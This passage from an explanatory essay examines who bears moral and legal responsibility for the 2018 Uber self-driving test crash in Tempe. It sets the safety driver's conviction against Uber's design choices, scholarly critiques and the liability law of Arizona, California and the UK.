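The defence account matters because it would make Uber's own instructions a cause of the distraction. Its serious weakness is that Vasquez originally told investigators she was monitoring the car's tablet and that neither phone was in use before the crash. Even if the later account is true, she spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road, and no message required a 26-second look. No trial tested the defence lawyers' arguments against the prosecution's evidence.

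### What the guilty plea settled

On 28 July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The offence was an undesignated felony, which the court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation.

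Under Arizona law, a person commits endangerment by recklessly exposing someone else to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Recklessness means knowing about a risk and disregarding it, which is more blameworthy than the criminal negligence in the original charge. But endangerment does not require proof that the defendant caused a death. The conviction therefore establishes that Vasquez risked other people's lives, but not that Herzberg would have survived if Vasquez had been watching.

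| | Part in the crash | Chance to prevent it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Was not watching the road | A few seconds, if she had been looking | Conviction and three years' probation |
| Uber | Built the software, switched off Volvo's braking and cut the crew to one | Months, with engineers and money | Settlement with the family, suspension from testing in Arizona, no criminal charge |
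| Arizona | Did little to oversee testing | Before it allowed the tests | NTSB recommendations, still unanswered |
| Herzberg | Crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired | Until she stepped into the car's path | Killed |

Prosecutors charged only the person who had the least time to prevent the crash. That isn't necessarily unjust, since criminal law mostly punishes bad choices rather than missed opportunities, but it is a reason not to treat the conviction as an explanation of the crash.

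### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" by analogy with the part of a car that collapses in a collision to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the person nearest the controls can absorb the moral and legal blame when a complex automated system fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. This can happen by accident or by design. The person has only limited control over the system, but is easy to identify and was there when it failed.

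The main examples in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and Air France 447. In both, operators were trying to do their jobs while the equipment gave them confusing information.

Vasquez's case fits the idea in some respects. She alone faced a criminal charge, though she had no say in how the software predicted a pedestrian's path, whether the car alerted her before it delayed braking, or how many people Uber put in the car. Her lawyers said she didn't know that Uber had switched off the Volvo braking system.

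The fit is poor on control, which matters most for blame. Vasquez had a working steering wheel and brake pedal, and the NTSB thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to use them. Nobody else decided where she looked, unless the defence was right about the work messages. If she chose to watch a television programme, it would be misleading to say she had little control.

Suppose the same car had hit Herzberg with a different driver, who was watching the road but whose mind had wandered after an hour of uneventful laps. Or suppose the driver had seen her but waited a second too long for the car to brake, as some of the Volvo employees did on the test track. Either driver could have done everything a cabin camera can check. Prosecuting either one for failing to prevent the crash would fit Elish's description much better, because the driver would be taking the blame for limits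 that nearly everyone shares.

Companies don't always escape this way. Air France and Airbus were convicted of manslaughter, though 17 years after the crash, and the convictions may be overturned on appeal.

### Smith on two false assumptions

In Stanford CIS's *Human Driver of 'Driverless' Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death*, Smith describes the Tempe crash as a vicious cycle in which the driver wrongly assumed that the software would be vigilant, and the software's designers wrongly assumed that the driver would be. The driver and the software were each meant to guard against the other's mistakes, but neither did when Herzberg crossed the road.

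The one-second delay before hard braking is the clearest example of the designers' half of the mistake. The delay was reasonable only if someone was watching, because the driver was supposed to act during that second. The driver's half is harder to establish because nobody can know exactly what Vasquez assumed, but 73 trips around the same loop would have given her plenty of reason to expect the car to handle the route.

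The two mistakes weren't equally excusable, though it's hard to say which was worse. Uber had told its drivers that the software would fail and explicitly instructed them not to rely on it, but Vasquez did. Uber relied on its drivers despite decades of research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation, and despite its own record of drivers using phones. It also had much longer than Vasquez to reconsider.

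Smith concluded that the company behind a self-driving car is its driver "conceptually and morally, even if not legally". Soon after the crash, he had already described the company's testing system, in *Uber's Fatal Crash*, as including both the vehicle and the driver. On that view, a safety driver who stops watching is a failed part of the company's system, and the company must answer for the failure as it would for a faulty sensor.

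This is a sound way to decide who should pay for the harm and who should redesign the test. It doesn't settle whether to punish the driver as well, because a driver, unlike a sensor, can choose to break a rule.

### Green on probable cause

Marc Green's main complaint is that the NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. He finds this astonishing because the NTSB had accepted that people are poor at monitoring reliable automation and that Uber had put Vasquez in that position.

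Green suspects that investigators label the event closest in time to the crash as the cause. If so, he says, they did it inconsistently, because Herzberg's crossing and the software's failure to recognise her were just as close. The NTSB listed the crossing as a contributing factor and left the software's failure out of its probable-cause statement. Green also cites a review of NTSB investigations in which the probable cause was human in 26 of 27 cases.

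Green proposes asking who had the most time, knowledge and resources to prevent the crash. He puts Uber and Herzberg ahead of Vasquez by that test. Uber could have kept the second crew member, reviewed its cabin video or chosen a smaller car, since an SUV is more likely than a saloon to kill a pedestrian it hits.

The test works well for Uber but less well for Herzberg. She could have waited for a gap in the traffic, but she had no way of knowing that the approaching car could not predict that a pedestrian would cross there, or that the person inside was looking down. A pedestrian who misjudges an ordinary driver often survives because the driver brakes.

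Green's test also differs from the NTSB's in that it looks for the best place to prevent the next crash, while the NTSB's identifies what went wrong in this one. As Kratter and Morrison pointed out, federal law keeps the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages. But "probable cause" is also the legal standard for an indictment, and most readers of a news report will take it to mean fault. Green is right that the wording does harm, even if the NTSB didn't intend it.

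Green goes further and claims that it made no difference that Vasquez looked away, because very few people supervising such a car would have avoided Herzberg even if they had been watching the road. He cites the poor light, her dark clothing and the lack of a timely warning from the car. His claim directly contradicts the NTSB. Green could be right that some attentive drivers would still have hit her, since there was little time to react. But it is much harder to believe that watching the road would not have helped at all, because even slightly earlier braking would have reduced the impact.

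In part of his argument, he also treats the car as Level 3, where a supervisor can expect a request to take over in good time. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, uses the same label and raises the question of whether anyone could reasonably have responded instantly. But Uber told its drivers to watch constantly. Their duty came from the test procedures, so the label shouldn't change what Vasquez owed to other people on the road.

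### Canellas and Haga on foreseeable inattention

In March 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a highway barrier in California, killing its driver, Walter Huang. Tesla said the crash could only have happened because he wasn't paying attention. In *Unsafe At Any Level*, Canellas and Haga (2020) objected that this had become the standard response from both Tesla and Uber. They had worked on how people interact with automation in aviation and military operations, and they thought such crashes were predictable.

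Canellas and Haga base their argument on foreseeability, which courts use to decide whether someone was negligent. A designer may be liable if, at the time of the accident, scientists knew of a systematic link between that kind of accident and a precaution the designer did not take. Canellas and Haga argue that researchers had known of such a link for nearly 70 years. Like Bainbridge, they object that engineers automate what they can and leave the rest to people, with little help when the automation fails.

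They compare the result to a two-person assignment in which only your colleague gets the instructions. You learn that your colleague may have to stop at any moment, that you must then finish the work immediately, and that any failure will be entirely your fault.

Canellas and Haga wrote mostly about Level 2 cars that people buy. One of their complaints, that carmakers sell drivers the fantasy of being a passenger, doesn't apply to safety drivers, whose employers tell them they are there to watch. The legal argument applies even more strongly to a test company than to a carmaker. Uber employed the safety driver, chose the route and the hours, and had video of its drivers using phones. It had also used one of the missing precautions, a second crew member, until a few months before the crash.

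Foreseeability gives a court a reason to hold the company liable, but it doesn't excuse the driver. A bar can foresee that some customers will drive home drunk, but those customers are still guilty. Canellas and Haga wrote only that drivers were not exclusively to blame, so a driver could still share the blame.

### The case for holding the driver answerable

Prosecutor Tiffany Brady told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. When the charge was announced, County Attorney Allister Adel said that anyone who gets behind the wheel has a responsibility to operate the vehicle safely, according to Fox Business' *Safety driver in autonomous Uber crash charged with negligent homicide*.

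This position has considerable merit. A safety driver accepts wages to supervise the car, which other people on the road can't do. Herzberg had not agreed to take part in a test. Vasquez had trained for the work, knew that the software made mistakes and knew that Uber prohibited phone use. If the law excused her because boredom is predictable, it would be hard to justify holding a night watchman or a lorry driver responsible for sleeping on the job.

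A lorry driver can't choose to stay awake indefinitely but can choose to pull over when sleepy, and courts can blame the driver for not doing so. Similarly, safety drivers can't choose to stay vigilant indefinitely, but they can stop the test when they notice their attention slipping. This argument for blaming them works only if they do notice, which the research on drivers' self-awareness makes doubtful, and if their employer lets them stop without penalty. A company that freely offers extra breaks has a stronger claim against a driver who carries on regardless.

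Brady's phrase also leaves out the record-keeping Uber had added to the driver's job. Vasquez's lawyer, Albert Morrison, told the judge that a crash was inevitable with only one employee in the car.

Vasquez's conviction is defensible on this reasoning, because streaming a programme during a test drive is a choice and not a lapse. But holding only her responsible is hard to defend, because her conviction may deter other safety drivers from using their phones but gives a company no reason to add a second person or leave the emergency braking on.

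### The law in Arizona, California and the United Kingdom

When prosecutors in California charged a Tesla owner with manslaughter over a crash on Autopilot, NHTSA said that every US state's law holds human drivers responsible for operating their vehicles, according to Fortune (2022). States have since accommodated cars with no human driver, but they have done much less to change the legal position of safety drivers.

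| | Safety driver aboard | Nobody driving |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Ordinary criminal law applies to the driver, as it did to Vasquez | The company behind the car can receive the traffic citation |
| California | The person in the driver's seat is the legal operator and must obey traffic law even when the automation is driving | Police can send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance |
| United Kingdom | The safety driver has the same legal duties as any other driver | Once the government authorises a car, a company answers for how it drives |

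In March 2018, Arizona's governor ordered companies testing empty cars to acknowledge that they could be cited if a car broke a traffic law. The legislature wrote rules for autonomous vehicles into law in 2021 and kept the distinction between cars with a licensed person ready to take over and cars without one.

California's statute defines the operator as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever caused the technology to engage. A company must also have $5 million in insurance or equivalent cover before it tests, which helps ensure that an injured person gets paid whatever happens to the driver. The notices of noncompliance, which date from July 2026, go to the company and not to an individual, and the DMV can consider them when deciding whether the company keeps its permit.

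The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes furthest in shifting responsibility away from the human driver, though not for test cars. It lets the government authorise a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is then responsible for how the vehicle drives. Some authorised cars will still need a person, the "user-in-charge", who can take over on request. That person can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, but becomes responsible again once the time allowed for a takeover runs out. In 2025, the government said it planned to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027.

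A prototype on trial has no such authorisation, so its safety driver gets no immunity. The government's code of practice for trials calls for a driver or operator, inside or outside the vehicle, who is ready, able and willing to take control. The Act's permits for automated passenger services can cover vehicles still on trial. These permits exempt the operator from taxi and bus licensing rules but do not relieve a safety driver of a driver's duties.

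The user-in-charge gets immunity because the government has decided that the car doesn't need watching, which nobody can say of a prototype. The safety driver therefore has less legal protection despite having the harder monitoring job.

British law offers another way to hold the company responsible. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, an organisation commits a crime if a gross breach of its duty of care causes a death and the way senior managers run its activities plays a substantial part in that breach. Jurors may consider whether attitudes or accepted practices inside the organisation encouraged the failure. If a crash like the one in Tempe happened in Britain, they could consider the unreviewed cabin video and the decision to send drivers out alone, as well as where the driver was looking.
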